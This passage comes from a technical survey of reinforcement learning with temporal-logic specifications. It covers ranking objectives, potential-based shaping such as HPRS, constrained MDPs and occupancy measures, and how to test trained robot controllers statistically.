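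The grid is also the only test of the ranked algorithm. Bozkurt's thesis, three years later, repeats the algorithm, theorem and experiment. Neither the theorem nor the experiment covers safety during training, when the robot at first chose at least half its actions at random.

### Ranking several temporal specifications

Filtering actions state by state is not enough to rank two or more recurrence specifications. Suppose one specification requires endless visits to room 1 and a lower-ranked one requires endless visits to room 2. Staying in room 2 never makes future visits to room 1 impossible, so every action passes the filter for the first specification. A robot that then optimizes for the second can stay in room 2 forever.

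Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-objective ω-Regular Reinforcement Learning*, solve this with extra memory. Each specification has its own automaton, and a tracker records which automata have made an accepting transition. The robot can submit this record for a reward, which also clears it. Each time it does so, the run ends with probability 1 − ζ and yields a reward equal to the sum of the recorded specifications' weights. The robot therefore does best to wait until the record contains every specification it can keep satisfying.

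The lowest-ranked specification has a weight of 1, and each higher one has at least 1 + 1/p times the weight of the one below it. Here p is the smallest nonzero difference between the probabilities with which two deterministic, memoryless policies in the product satisfy the same specification. If p is 0.01, three specifications can have weights of 10,201, 101 and 1. Weights can enforce this ranking because the best policy can be found by comparing finitely many policies, whose differences have a nonzero minimum. The QoC return in the two-state example has no such minimum, because waiting longer always improves it slightly.

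Like the tolerances, p depends on unknown probabilities. In the experiments, each weight was usually 10 or 20 times the next, which is safe for differences of at least 0.11 or 0.053. In one grid, a robot moves one or two cells at a time with even odds. It has to patrol one of two pairs of fields, avoid dangerous fields and visit a charger once. The learned policies had these probabilities:

| Ranking | Patrol | No danger | Charger |
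|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol, then danger, then charger | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Danger, then patrol, then charger | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Patrol first, danger and charger equal | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

These results match what Hahn and colleagues calculated by hand. Every experiment took less than four minutes, including some with more than 700,000 product states, but they tuned the learning parameters manually for each problem. They also say that their method and that of Bozkurt and colleagues complement each other. A designer can merge several specifications into one top-priority objective and rank the QoC return below it.

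*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* studies a machine that learns in a single run without resets. Its convergence proof for ranking a specification above the average reward makes two main assumptions. The first is that the machine can get from any state to any other, so it can recover from every mistake, though a somewhat weaker condition is also enough. The second is that a run that satisfies the specification still does so after any finite stretch is added to its start. The patrol formula meets this condition, but "never touch the wall" does not, because the machine could touch the wall during the added stretch. The closest permitted formula is ◇□¬*wall*, which allows the machine to touch the wall any finite number of times.

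### Potential-based shaping

Tables of values do not suit a racing car or a walking robot, whose states are continuous. One alternative is to build the ranking into a single reward and train a neural network on it. The main tool for this is potential-based shaping, which adds guidance to a reward without changing which policy is best. The designer assigns each state a potential Ψ(s), higher for more promising states, and replaces the reward R with

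R′ = R + γΨ(s′) − Ψ(s)

Over a run, each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel and leave only −Ψ(s₀), which is the same for every policy. If the potential is the negative of the distance to a target, a robot gains reward when it approaches and loses it when it retreats, so it gains no net reward by driving back and forth.

If a run ends after finitely many steps, the potential of the last state also remains in the sum. The designer has to set it to zero, or policies that end in different states will get different bonuses.

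*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* notes that the practical benefit of potential-based rewards is uncertain, since reports of faster learning come mostly from grid worlds and other small systems, and most successes in robotics have used simpler, direct rewards.

### HPRS: a ranking inside one reward

*HPRS* (Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues, 2025) uses a potential to rank three classes of requirements: safety, a single target, and comfort. In its main example, a car must avoid the walls and complete a lap. The five comfort requirements cover the car's position on the track, minimum and maximum speed, steering angle and smoothness of control.

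Each requirement has a score between 0 and 1. A safety score is 1 if the state is safe and 0 if it is not, while target and comfort scores rise gradually. The method multiplies each score by the scores of all higher-ranked requirements, and the sum of these products is the potential. For the car, this gives:

| State of the car | Potential |
|---|---|
| Touching a wall | 0 |
| Half a lap done, all comfort scores 0 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 |
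| Lap complete, all comfort scores 0 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Half a lap done, all comfort scores 1 | 1 + 0.5 + 5 × 0.5 = 4 |
| Lap complete, all comfort scores 1 | 1 + 1 + 5 = 7 |

Because the terms are multiplied, comfort adds nothing to the potential after a crash and adds more as the car nears its target. But the ranking is not strict, because half a lap driven comfortably has a higher potential than a full lap driven without comfort.

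Berducci and colleagues prove that their shaping preserves optimality, but only for a base reward of 1 in states that meet the target and 0 elsewhere, in undiscounted episodes that end if the car crashes. A policy that is optimal for this reward may not be the safest one. In the grid of Bozkurt and colleagues, if the target were to reach the right-hand side once, the optimal policy would take the route through the marked cell, which succeeds without a violation 80% of the time. The proof also does not set the potential to zero at the end of an episode.

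The training runs fall outside the proof for another reason. In the four classic control tasks, the learner used a discount factor γ of 0.99, but the shaping term was Ψ(s′) − Ψ(s), without γ. Discounting then keeps the terms from cancelling completely, as with the earlier reward for reducing the error, and the learner effectively receives an extra 1% of the potential at every step. Comfort can therefore influence the optimal policy even though the base reward does not include it.

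The experiments compared HPRS with expert-written rewards and with weighted sums of the requirements. The figures below are the percentage of 500 test episodes in which the controller was safe and reached its target.

| Task | HPRS | Expert reward | Equal weights | Weights 1, ½, ¼ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole with obstacle | 87 | 78 | 90 | 78 |
| Lunar lander with obstacle | 91 | 72 | 91 | 91 |
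| Two-legged walker | 96 | 99 | 40 | 43 |
| Walker on rough ground | 85 | 29 | 3 | 3 |
| Driving | 73 | 74 | 69 | 75 |
| Following another car | 99 | 97 | 73 | 81 |
| Four-legged robot | 90 | 96 | 73 | 7 |
| Humanoid | 74 | 99 | 0 | 0 |

HPRS was the most consistent of these methods and needed no weight tuning. The weighted sums did well on some tasks and failed on others. For the four-legged robot, weighting the target half as much as safety, and comfort a quarter as much, cut the success rate from 73% to 7%. Two rewards based on the robustness of temporal-logic formulas did worse than the weighted sums, with success rates of at most 49%.

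Berducci and colleagues say that HPRS comes within 5% of the best method on every task, using a measure that weights success by comfort. On the humanoid task, HPRS scores 0.28 on this measure and the expert reward scores 0.23. But if reaching the target ranks above comfort, the expert reward is better here, with a success rate of 99% compared with 74% for HPRS.

With the comfort requirements, the walker kept its body at a comfortable angle 80% of the time, up from 33% when they were removed, and the car's controls were smooth 70% of the time, up from 32%. Comfort requirements can conflict with each other. With them, the car stayed below its maximum speed 99% of the time, up from 36%, but above its minimum speed only 48% of the time, down from 89%.

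The trained controllers also drove real one-tenth-scale cars, alone and behind another car, but Berducci and colleagues report no success rates for these trials. HPRS cannot express an endless patrol, because its targets are goals that the controller must reach, or reach and hold, within an episode. A designer who wants firmer control over safety can remove it from the shaped reward and treat it as a constraint. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) does this and uses HPRS only for target and comfort requirements.

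### What a strict ranking gives up

A strict ranking gives up any amount of performance for the smallest gain in safety. Suppose the patrol robot only has to reach room 2 once, and even the wide hall has a one-in-a-billion risk of a scrape. Staying in room 1 is slightly safer, so the robot never leaves. In the HPRS tests on rough ground, one of the robustness rewards produced walkers that were safe in 98% of episodes but never reached the target. HPRS walkers were safe in 85% of episodes and reached the target in all of those. A strict ranking by these rates places the HPRS walkers second.

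The objection is weaker when some policy can be perfectly safe and still do the task, because the ranking then rules out only the actions that put safety at risk. In a physical system with random disturbances, though, almost every movement carries some risk and two actions are rarely equally safe, so the lower-ranked objectives have almost no influence.

The usual reply is to deliberately allow a tolerance so that the task can get done. Hahn and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that decides in advance how many times to flip two coins together, up to four. The first coin lands heads with probability 1/12 and the second with probability 1/4. Safety requires that the first coin never land heads, and success requires that the second do so at least once.

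| Flips | Safety | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.68 |

If safety takes strict priority, the agent never flips the coins and never succeeds. If it may give up 0.1 in the probability of staying safe, it flips once, and if it may give up 0.2, it flips twice. The designer still has to choose how much safety the agent may give up, but a probability of failure may be easier to judge than a weight.

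This works because the agent makes only one decision. A controller that applies a tolerance at every step can lose far more in total, as the robot does in the narrow hall, and may never finish its task. Suppose reaching a goal gives a reward of 1, the discount factor γ is 0.99, and resting saves energy. Each step of rest lowers the value of the goal by 1%, so a tolerance of 2% always permits another, and the robot can rest forever. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that controllers can fail to reach the goal in this way whether the tolerance is a fixed amount or a percentage.

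A tolerance on the whole run avoids both problems, and Skalse and colleagues also present a method for neural networks that uses one. It first improves the policy on the top objective and then, more slowly, on the next one, provided the top objective's return stays within a tolerance of the level it reached. The designer does not need to know beforehand how much safety is achievable. The proof covers only the final policy, so the controller can still behave unsafely while it learns.

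## Treating the specification as a constraint

A designer may accept a small, stated risk but not want to trade it against energy or speed. The specification can then set a limit on that risk, and the controller maximises its QoC return among the policies that stay within the limit. Massiani and colleagues showed that no fixed penalty reliably enforces a limit above zero, and a strict ranking cannot include one.

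The standard model is the constrained MDP, which adds a second signal, the cost c, and a limit L on its discounted sum:

maximise E[Σ γᵗR(sₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗc(sₜ)] ≤ L

### Adjusting the weight during learning

The Lagrangian method subtracts the cost from the reward, multiplied by a weight κ, and adjusts κ while the controller learns:

κ ← max(0, κ + α × (estimated cost − L))

Here α is a small step size. The weight κ rises while the policy's cost exceeds the limit L and falls while the cost is below it. The designer chooses L, which is in the same units as the cost, and the algorithm searches for κ.

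The search for the weight κ does not always converge. In the earlier two-state example, the controller never visits s₁ if the bonus for a visit is below 1, and visits it every second step if the bonus is above 1. Suppose the designer requires at least 10 discounted visits to s₁, with γ = 0.99, and κ acts as the bonus. While the controller makes no visits, κ rises. Once κ passes 1, the discounted total jumps to 49.7 and κ falls again. The weight keeps moving around 1, and an exact learner switches between never visiting s₁ and visiting it far more often than required.

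A designer can instead save the policies from training and draw one at random for each run. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues found the same problem with long-run averages. They make the weights part of the state and keep updating them after training, so the deployed controller switches between policies itself.

### A limit on cost is not a limit on probability

Several very different policies meet the requirement of 10 discounted visits:

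| Policy | Discounted visits | QoC return | Probability of visiting s₁ for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| In s₀, move to s₁ with probability 0.112 at each step | 10 | 90 | 1 |
| Draw once: visit every second step (20% of runs) or never | 10 | 90 | 0.2 |
| Visit every second step for 24 steps, then never again | 10.7 | 89.3 | 0 |

The constraint cannot distinguish these policies, because it counts early visits and averages over runs. Safety limits have the same weakness. Suppose each scrape of the wall costs 1 and the limit on expected discounted cost is 0.1. A robot that always scrapes the wall once, at step 230, has a cost of 0.099 and meets the limit. A robot that scrapes it at the start in 12% of runs, and never otherwise, has a cost of 0.12 and exceeds the limit, even though it avoids the wall entirely in 88% of runs.

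For a safety specification, the designer can make the two limits agree by assigning a cost of 1 to the first violation, ending the run there and not discounting. The expected cost is then the probability of a violation. For recurrence, the expected return of the accepting-state reward is close to the satisfaction probability if r is small enough, so the designer can put the limit on that return.

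Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Optimization with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints*, object that limits on expected cost are hard to set and interpret, and unsuitable when safety is critical. *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses this approach, adding up several costs with fixed weights in a discounted constrained MDP. With a single limit on such a sum, a low cost on one requirement can offset a high cost on another.

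### Probability limits need memory and random draws

Under a limit on discounted cost, some memoryless random policy is always optimal. Limits on probability can require memory. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (Wagner, Witzman and Ong, 2025) gives the example of a controller that can wait or gamble. The gamble leads to the target or to a forbidden state with even odds, and the controller must avoid the forbidden state with probability 0.9, so it should gamble in exactly 20% of runs. A memoryless policy cannot do this, because if it gambles with any fixed nonzero probability per step, it is certain to gamble eventually.

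In the solution, the controller makes one random draw at the start and then either always waits or gambles. In a fleet of these robots, one in five would take a gamble with a 50% chance of failure and the rest would only wait. The designer who set the 10% limit may not have intended this.

Wagner and colleagues study controllers that maximise the probability of meeting one recurrence objective subject to a limit on another. They prove that a random choice between two deterministic policies is always enough if the controller has one bit of memory to record which of the two target sets it visited last.

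*Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies* (Xuan and Wang, 2026) covers formulas that a finite part of a run can satisfy, such as a requirement to reach a place. For example, a robot might have to pass an inspection with probability at least 0.9 and reach a goal as often as possible. Half its runs start in room 1, where each inspection attempt succeeds with probability 0.1 and the robot can retry. The other half start in room 2, where the robot must choose between the inspection and the goal.

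In room 1, the best policy repeats the attempt until it succeeds and then goes to the goal, so it has to remember whether the inspection has happened. In room 2, the policy picks the inspection with probability 0.8. Overall, the robot passes the inspection with probability 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 and reaches the goal with probability 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6.

Such problems always have an optimal policy with three modes. The controller starts with a policy that balances the two formulas, and once it has satisfied one of them, it switches to the best policy for the other. If the model is known, a linear program finds all three. The method does not carry over directly to recurrence tasks, because the controller never finishes one and so never reaches a point where it can switch.

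### Two occupancy measures for a known model

Neither of these papers includes a QoC return. Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo (2020), in *Synthesis of Discounted-Reward Optimal Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, maximise one subject to satisfying an LTL formula with probability 1. They assume that the model is known and that a policy satisfying this constraint exists.

Their method describes a policy by how often it uses each action in each state. In the product MDP, the discounted occupancy measure is

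y(s, a) = Σ γᵗ Pr(the controller is in s and takes a at step t)

The QoC return is then Σ r(s, a)y(s, a), which is linear in y. A set of non-negative numbers y is a valid measure if it balances in every state:

Σₐ y(s, a) = [1 if s is the start, otherwise 0] + γ Σ y(s′, a′)P(s′, a′, s)

Without a specification, these equations and the return form a linear program. An automaton's jump takes up a step in the product but no time in the real plant, so Kalagarla and colleagues correct for it by dividing all later rewards by γ.

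The measure y is not enough to check the formula because it combines probability with time. With γ = 0.99, a visit that is certain to happen at step 69 adds about 0.5 to y, and so does a visit at step 0 that happens in half the runs. Checking a requirement of probability 1 means distinguishing these two cases.

The LTL formula therefore gets its own measure, x. It uses the sink construction of Hahn and colleagues, in which each accepting transition ends the run with probability 1 − ζ. The value x(s, a) is the expected undiscounted number of times that the controller takes action a in state s before the run ends. If the total flow into the sink is 1, the controller satisfies the formula with probability 1. However, x cannot replace y, because it gives a reward at step 5 the same weight as one at step 500.

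The measures x and y must come from the same policy. Otherwise, in the two-state example, the solver could take x from a controller that always moves and y from one that always stays. It would then report a return of 100 and a satisfied formula, though no single policy achieves both. Requiring equal action probabilities in x and y would make the program non-linear, so Kalagarla and colleagues instead add a binary variable Δ(s, a) for each action, allow at most one Δ per state to be 1, and force x(s, a) and y(s, a) to be 0 wherever Δ(s, a) is 0. This gives a mixed-integer linear program, which standard solvers can handle.

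The binary variables also limit the result to deterministic policies on the product. There are finitely many of these, so a best one exists, but its return can be far below that of other policies. In the two-state example with a one-state automaton, the only deterministic policy that satisfies the formula has a return of 50.25, while randomized policies have returns arbitrarily close to 100.

The main case study is a version of the baby-monitoring task described earlier, again set in a nursery with 20 cells. The robot must also always avoid a danger zone. Each move goes sideways with probability 0.2. The automaton has 57 states and the product has 1,140, so the optimization problem has 9,121 continuous and 4,560 binary variables. The solver took less than ten minutes. When the reward for moving up was 1 instead of 2, the optimal policy moved up less often, as expected.

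The size of the program is a poor guide to how long the solver will take. On a grid of 100 cells, the solver took 46 seconds with a reward of 10 at the baby's cell and 85 minutes with a reward of 50, although the program had the same number of variables and constraints in both cases.

A designer may know the plant's dynamics but not the reward, for example because it depends on an operator's preferences. *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints* (2015) first computes a permissive strategy, which allows several actions in each situation and satisfies the specification whichever one the controller takes. The learner then looks for the highest worst-case return using only those actions, so it never violates the specification while learning. For safety formulas, the strategy can include every way of satisfying the specification, but for other formulas it may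 leave out the best one.

### Learning from a simulator

Voloshin and colleagues do not need to know the transition probabilities. They look for the policy with the lowest cost among those with the highest satisfaction probability, even if that probability is below 1. Their assumptions are:

- The MDP has finitely many states and actions, and every cost is positive.
- The learner has a simulator that it can start in any state with any action.
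- The designer knows a number β such that every possible transition has at least probability β.

Such a lower bound makes a sample guarantee possible. With a few multiples of 1/β samples per action, the learner can find the sets of states in which the controller can stay forever while repeatedly returning to an accepting state. Voloshin and colleagues plan a low-cost policy inside each set and a low-cost route from the start to the sets, then join the two.

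Inside a set, the controller mostly follows the lowest-cost loop and occasionally takes a random action, as in the near-optimal policies of Bozkurt and colleagues. Voloshin and colleagues acknowledge that a robot that must walk between an office and a coffee room may therefore take exponentially long to complete a round trip. They suggest adding time limits to the formula or choosing costs that favour frequent visits.

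Leaving out logarithmic factors, the number of samples needed for each state and action is

1/β + (1/ε_V²) × [S²V⁴/(c_min² ε_φ⁴) + λ² Σ Aᵢ²c_max²/(1 − Δᵢ)²]

- ε_φ and ε_V are the errors that the designer accepts in the satisfaction probability and in the cost.
- S is the number of product states, and Aᵢ is the number in the i-th accepting set.
- V is an upper bound on the total cost, and c_min and c_max are the lowest and highest costs per step.
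- λ is the weight on long-run cost, and Δᵢ is close to 1 if the process in set i forgets its past slowly.

Halving ε_φ multiplies the term that contains it by 16. For the satisfaction probability alone, Wagner and colleagues reduce the dependence on the error ε from 1/ε⁴ to 1/ε², which lowers the factor from 100 million to 10,000 at ε = 0.01. They also prove that a term like 1/β is unavoidable.

In practice the learner needed far fewer samples than the theory required. In a small Pacman game, where the agent had to collect food and always avoid a ghost, the theory required about 350 samples per state and action just to find the accepting sets, but the algorithm found a good policy after 11. It also learned much faster than a Q-learning method, whether or not that method's reward included extra guidance. On a task in which a car must climb a hill, Q-learning did fairly well with the guidance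 and failed without it.

### Rewarding partial rounds

Shah and colleagues, whose experiments with different weights appeared earlier, handle continuous states by training a neural network on the QoC reward plus λ times a specification reward. They start from the Lagrangian but keep λ fixed, because a large enough weight should make the learner maximise the specification reward first. Their sufficient weight is

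λ > (R_max − R_min)/[ε(1 − γ)]

where ε is the gap in specification value between the best policies and all others. With rewards from 0 to 1, γ = 0.99 and a gap of 0.1, λ has to exceed 1,000.

The assumption that this gap exists is strong. A randomized policy that takes a risky action very rarely can have a specification value arbitrarily close to the best, which leaves no gap. Shah and colleagues treat λ as a setting to tune and note that designers often cannot check whether the gap exists.

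The paper's main contribution, cycle experience replay, deals with rare rewards. It lists every path through the automaton from one accepting state to the next. After a run, it checks how far the robot got along each path, gives a reward of 1/n for each new step on a path of n steps, and keeps the path with the highest total. Suppose the robot has to visit red, green and yellow regions and reaches only red and green. On the path that visits the three in turn, it gets 1/3 twice, for a total of 2/3. On a two-step path that requires red, then green and yellow at the same moment, it would get only 1/2, so the algorithm uses the three-step path. The designer does not have to know in advance which paths are physically possible.

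Two of the tasks use simulated robots. In Zones, the robot must keep visiting four coloured regions, and hazard areas reduce its performance reward. In Buttons, it must keep pressing two buttons without touching moving obstacles, and bonus regions add reward. For these tasks, the method also rewards the robot for getting closer to the next region or button.

| Training reward | Zones: accepting visits | Zones: performance | Buttons: accepting visits | Buttons: performance |
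|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial rounds and performance | 1.8 | −27.8 | 2.6 | 30.4 |
| Accepting visits and performance | 0 | −3.8 | 0 | 118.8 |
| Accepting visits only | 0 | −2.7 | 0.6 | 13.2 |

The learners that ignored the task scored higher on performance, so the task and the reward were in conflict. In Zones, however, removing the performance reward did not help the learner in the last row, which suggests that its main problem was finding an accepting state at all. Two other rewards, based on robustness scores, led to no accepting visits in either task. About two visits per run show that the robot can repeat its round, but they are little evidence that it would continue indefinitely.

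### Safety limits that change by stage

Some safety requirements apply only during part of a task. The formula (¬*zone* U *goal1*) ∧ ○◇*goal2* forbids a zone only until the robot reaches its first goal. Automaton Constrained Q-Learning, the method of Manganaris and colleagues, derives these limits from the formula's automaton. In each automaton state, it forbids the labels that lead to a state from which acceptance is impossible, and it takes the current goals from the remaining transitions.

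The method does not add up costs. Each step has a safety score, which is negative if the robot violates the current limit, and the constraint concerns the lowest score in the run:

E[min over t of c(sₜ, aₜ)] > 0

One network estimates this minimum and another estimates the return. The robot takes the action with the highest estimated return among those with a positive safety estimate. Manganaris and colleagues argue that predicting whether a run will ever become unsafe is easier than predicting a long sum of costs. To make goal rewards more frequent, the learner also uses hindsight experience replay, which treats places it reached by accident as if they had been its goals.

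The experiments covered five tasks on a simulated point mass, a quadcopter and a four-legged "ant". The baselines were the Logical Options Framework, which learns a separate policy for each goal, and a reward-machine method that ends an episode after a violation. The table shows the percentage of successful episodes.

| Task | New method: point, quadcopter, ant | Logical Options: point, quadcopter, ant |
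|---|---|---|
| Two goals in order | 84, 100, 99 | 99, 99, 91 |
| Two goals in any order | 99, 93, 99 | 100, 93, 76 |
| One goal, always avoid a zone | 100, 95, 85 | 0, 15, 9 |
| Avoid a zone until the first goal | 60, 98, 88 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Loop between two goals, always avoid a zone | 63, 83, 78 | 0, 0, 0 |

The Logical Options Framework matched the new method on most tasks without safety limits but almost always failed on tasks with them. The reward-machine method succeeded in 61% of episodes on one point-mass task and in less than 4% on all other tasks. When Manganaris and colleagues replaced the minimum with a discounted sum of costs, success on safety tasks fell from 75% to 5%, even with the best of four cost limits.

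Some averages make training look more reliable than it was. The 60% in the table has a standard deviation of 54.8 points over five training runs, which is what three perfect runs and two complete failures would give. For the looping task, one safe loop in 1,000 steps counted as success.

The constraint also averages over runs. If the lowest safety score is 1 in 80% of runs and −1 in the other 20%, the expected minimum is 0.6, so the policy satisfies the constraint even though it fails in one run out of five. This matters less for plants with little randomness. A policy trained to move a robot arm to three goals in order around two obstacles succeeded in all 16 simulated trials and then ran on the real arm in a storage cabinet. The method used for the arm has no separate QoC reward, because its reward counts the steps the robot spends in accepting states.

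### Control cost under signal temporal logic

*Deep reinforcement learning under signal temporal logic constraints using Lagrangian relaxation* (Ikemoto and Ushio, 2022) keeps the control cost, such as fuel use, separate from the specification. It maximises the QoC return subject to a lower limit on an STL reward, and adjusts the weight κ during training.

The STL reward depends on recent history. Suppose a robot on a line must visit both the negative and the positive side in every window of four steps. At position 1.5, it must turn back at once if its last three positions were −0.5, 0.5 and 1.0, but not if they were −1.5, −2.5 and −0.5. The learner's state therefore has to cover the whole window. To keep the state small, Ikemoto and Ushio replace the past positions with one number per part of the formula, which records how recently the robot met an "eventually" condition or how long it has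 met an "always" condition. This keeps the state Markov if all the time windows end at the same step.

For a formula that must hold in every window, the reward is −1 when the latest window violates it and −exp(−β) otherwise, where β is a positive constant. If β is large, the return is roughly minus the discounted number of violated windows. The limit therefore applies to the expected return, not to the probability of satisfying the formula. Ikemoto and Ushio treat this limit as a tuning parameter, with higher values giving more cautious policies, so the designer tunes a limit instead of a weight.

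Early in training, a learner given both rewards may reduce control cost while rarely satisfying the signal temporal logic (STL) formula. Two-phase training therefore starts with the STL reward alone and adds the control cost once the learner has collected enough successful experience. This method could also help with other specifications, since Shah and colleagues saw learners ignore the task in the same way.

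The reward machines for STL that Bozkurt and colleagues built in 2026 do not include a control cost.

### Which performance to measure

Suppose two machines both satisfy the specification. Machine A uses 5 units of energy per step for its first 100 steps and 1 per step after that. Machine B always uses 2. Which is better depends on how the designer adds up the energy:

| Measure of cost | A | B | Lower cost |
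|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum, γ = 0.99 | 354 | 200 | B |
| Discounted sum, γ = 0.999 | 1,381 | 2,000 | A |
| Long-run average | 1 | 2 | A |
| Start-up cost + 100 × average | 600 | 200 | B |
| Start-up cost + 1,000 × average | 1,500 | 2,000 | A |

A discounted sum gives little weight to rewards in the distant future. Kalagarla and colleagues chose it because it covers both the start of a mission and its long run in one objective. But they used γ = 0.9 in the nursery, so rewards after step 44 contribute less than 1% of the highest possible return.

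The long-run average ignores anything that happens only for a limited time. *Optimal control in Markov decision processes via distributed optimization* (Fu, Han and Topcu, 2015) gives linear programs for discounted reward and for the long-run average, which differ in only a few places. For the average, γ becomes 1, the starting state drops out of the balance equations, and the variables add up to 1. Each variable then represents the long-run share of time the controller spends on an action, instead of discounted time. The program for the average assumes that the average does not depend on the starting state.

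Voloshin and colleagues give an example of how a one-time event can leave a long-run average unchanged. On one network route, a hacker always reads a packet and passes it on. On another, a hacker steals the packet with some probability and otherwise leaves it alone. The reading happens only once, so it does not affect the average. To give the second route a lower cost, the designer would have to assign received packets a higher recurring cost than stolen ones.

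Their own measure is the start-up cost plus λ times the long-run average, as in the last two rows of the table. In effect, λ is the number of steps of normal operation that the designer wants to count. The measure does not depend on when start-up costs occur. It covers only runs that satisfy the formula, so a controller can waste any amount of energy in runs that fail.

The methods differ most in the knowledge of the plant they require. Their guarantees apply to finite models or assume that the learner finds an exact optimum. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes guarantees for learning LTL objectives with continuous states and actions as an open problem.

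| Method | Model needed | Specification | Performance measure | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalagarla and colleagues | full model | LTL, with probability 1 | discounted return | best deterministic policy on the product |
| Xuan and Wang | full model | two finite tasks, one with a probability limit | none | optimal policy |
| *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints* | full model, unknown reward | LTL | worst-case discounted return | no violations, even in training; best return for some formulas |
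| Voloshin and colleagues | simulator and lower bound on probabilities | LTL, with the highest probability | start-up plus weighted average cost | near-optimal, with a sample bound |
| Wagner and colleagues | simulator and bounds on probabilities and settling time | two recurrence objectives, one with a probability limit | none | near-optimal, with a sample bound |
| Shah and colleagues | none | LTL | discounted return | near-highest satisfaction probability at an exact optimum, if λ is large enough and a gap exists |
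| Manganaris and colleagues | none | recurrence-class formulas with safety limits by stage | none beyond time in accepting states | convergence for finite models |
| Ikemoto and Ushio | none | STL with time limits | discounted return | none |

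## Testing a trained controller against each objective

Training a neural network rarely reaches the exact optimum that many of these guarantees assume, so the designer has to test the trained controller. The total return is a poor test score because a good result on one objective can hide a failure on another. For example, one of the robustness rewards that Berducci and colleagues tested produced robots that were almost always safe but never reached their target.

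### Separate scores

For the patrol robot, a test should report the share of runs without a scrape, the share that met the patrol requirement, and the average QoC return. Reporting the return for successful runs separately is also useful, because a crash that ends a run early makes its return hard to compare with the others.

Berducci and colleagues compare rewards using a score that is not used in training. An episode gets 1 point for safety, 1/2 for reaching the target and up to 1/4 for comfort. An unsafe episode gets at most 0.75, so a safe one always ranks higher, but averaging over episodes can rank a less safe controller above a safer one. A controller that is always safe but achieves nothing else averages 1.0. One that crashes and scores zero in 40% of episodes but is perfect in the rest averages 0.6 × 1.75 = 1.05. They avoid this problem in their results table by listing the success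 rates separately.

### Test conditions

The QoC return in a test should leave out shaping terms, bonuses and penalties that the designer added only to help the learner. With an exit penalty of 35 billion, like the one De Lellis and colleagues used, a single exit in 1,000 runs can shift the average by up to 35 million. (Their return threshold does need the bonus and penalty, but it applies to single runs.)

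The test also has to use the policy that engineers will deploy, which often takes only the trained policy's most likely action in each state. In the two-state example, a controller that moves to s₁ with probability 0.01 visits s₁ infinitely often, but a version that always takes the most likely action stays in s₀ forever.

Test runs should be longer than training episodes. If the patrol robot crosses the narrow hall every ten steps, about 90% of its 100-step runs have no safety violations, but only about one in 23,000 of its 10,000-step runs has none. A safety rate is therefore hard to interpret without the run length.

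Starting states, disturbances and random seeds should vary too. Berducci and colleagues trained ten controllers per reward and tested each in 50 episodes, using the same starting conditions for every reward. The 500 episodes per reward give good estimates for those ten controllers, but they are only ten trials of the training method. Similarly, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of robot hands, says that claims about handling unseen objects should be judged by the number of objects tested, not the number of attempts.

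The designer may not know the plant exactly. *A Bayesian Framework for Safe Optimal Control of Unknown Systems* (2026) draws plant parameters, current states and disturbances from a distribution fitted to measured data, and simulates the controller once for each draw. The results then account for this uncertainty, provided that the assumed type of model is right.

### How many runs

Ten episodes give only a rough estimate of a controller's success rate. According to *RoboLab* (2026), a benchmark for robot policies, a success rate near 50% measured over ten episodes is uncertain by about 30 percentage points either way, and 100 episodes reduce this to about 10. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* recommends 57 matched pairs of trials to detect a 20-point difference between two controllers.

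Violations of a safety specification should be rare, so a test may not contain any. If each run has a violation with probability p, then n independent runs are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value that makes this probability 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this approximation for n above 30 to surgeons who had not yet seen a complication. If the test contains violations, the limit is the value of p at which that many violations or fewer would occur only 5% of the time.

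| Violations seen | Upper limit after 300 runs | Upper limit after 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99% | 0.030% |
| 1 | 1.57% | 0.047% |
| 3 | 2.56% | 0.078% |

After 300 runs without a violation, the designer can be 95% confident that the violation probability is below about 1% per run. That is weak evidence for a machine that must not fail, because a controller that fails in 0.5% of runs still has a 22% chance of passing this test. Showing at the same confidence that the probability is below one in a million takes about three million runs without a violation.

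The limit also applies only to runs of the tested length. Suppose 10,000 runs of 1,000 steps are all clean, and the real mission lasts a million steps. If every stretch of 1,000 steps carries the same risk, the upper limit for the whole mission is 26%, or nearly 100% with only 300 clean runs.

These limits do not hold if the designer chooses the controller by its test results. Suppose ten candidates each have a true violation probability of 1%. The chance that at least one of them completes 300 runs without a violation is about 40%. *A Bayesian Framework for Safe Optimal Control of Unknown Systems* therefore uses fresh test scenarios for each attempt and divides the permitted 5% error among the attempts. With ten candidates, each gets 0.5%, and showing a violation probability below 1% takes 528 violation-free runs per candidate instead of 299.

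Stopping as soon as the results look good causes a similar error. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning for robots, notes that limits for a fixed number of runs do not hold if testing stops early, so a designer who wants that option needs a sequential test. It adds that trials on real robots may not be independent, for example if they share a setup or an operator, and that the limits do not cover conditions that differ from the test.

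### Checking recurrence

No finite run can prove or disprove the patrol formula, so its verdict stays "undecided" for every test run in the three-valued version of LTL studied in *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026). A test result of "100% recurrence" is only a count of visits during the run.

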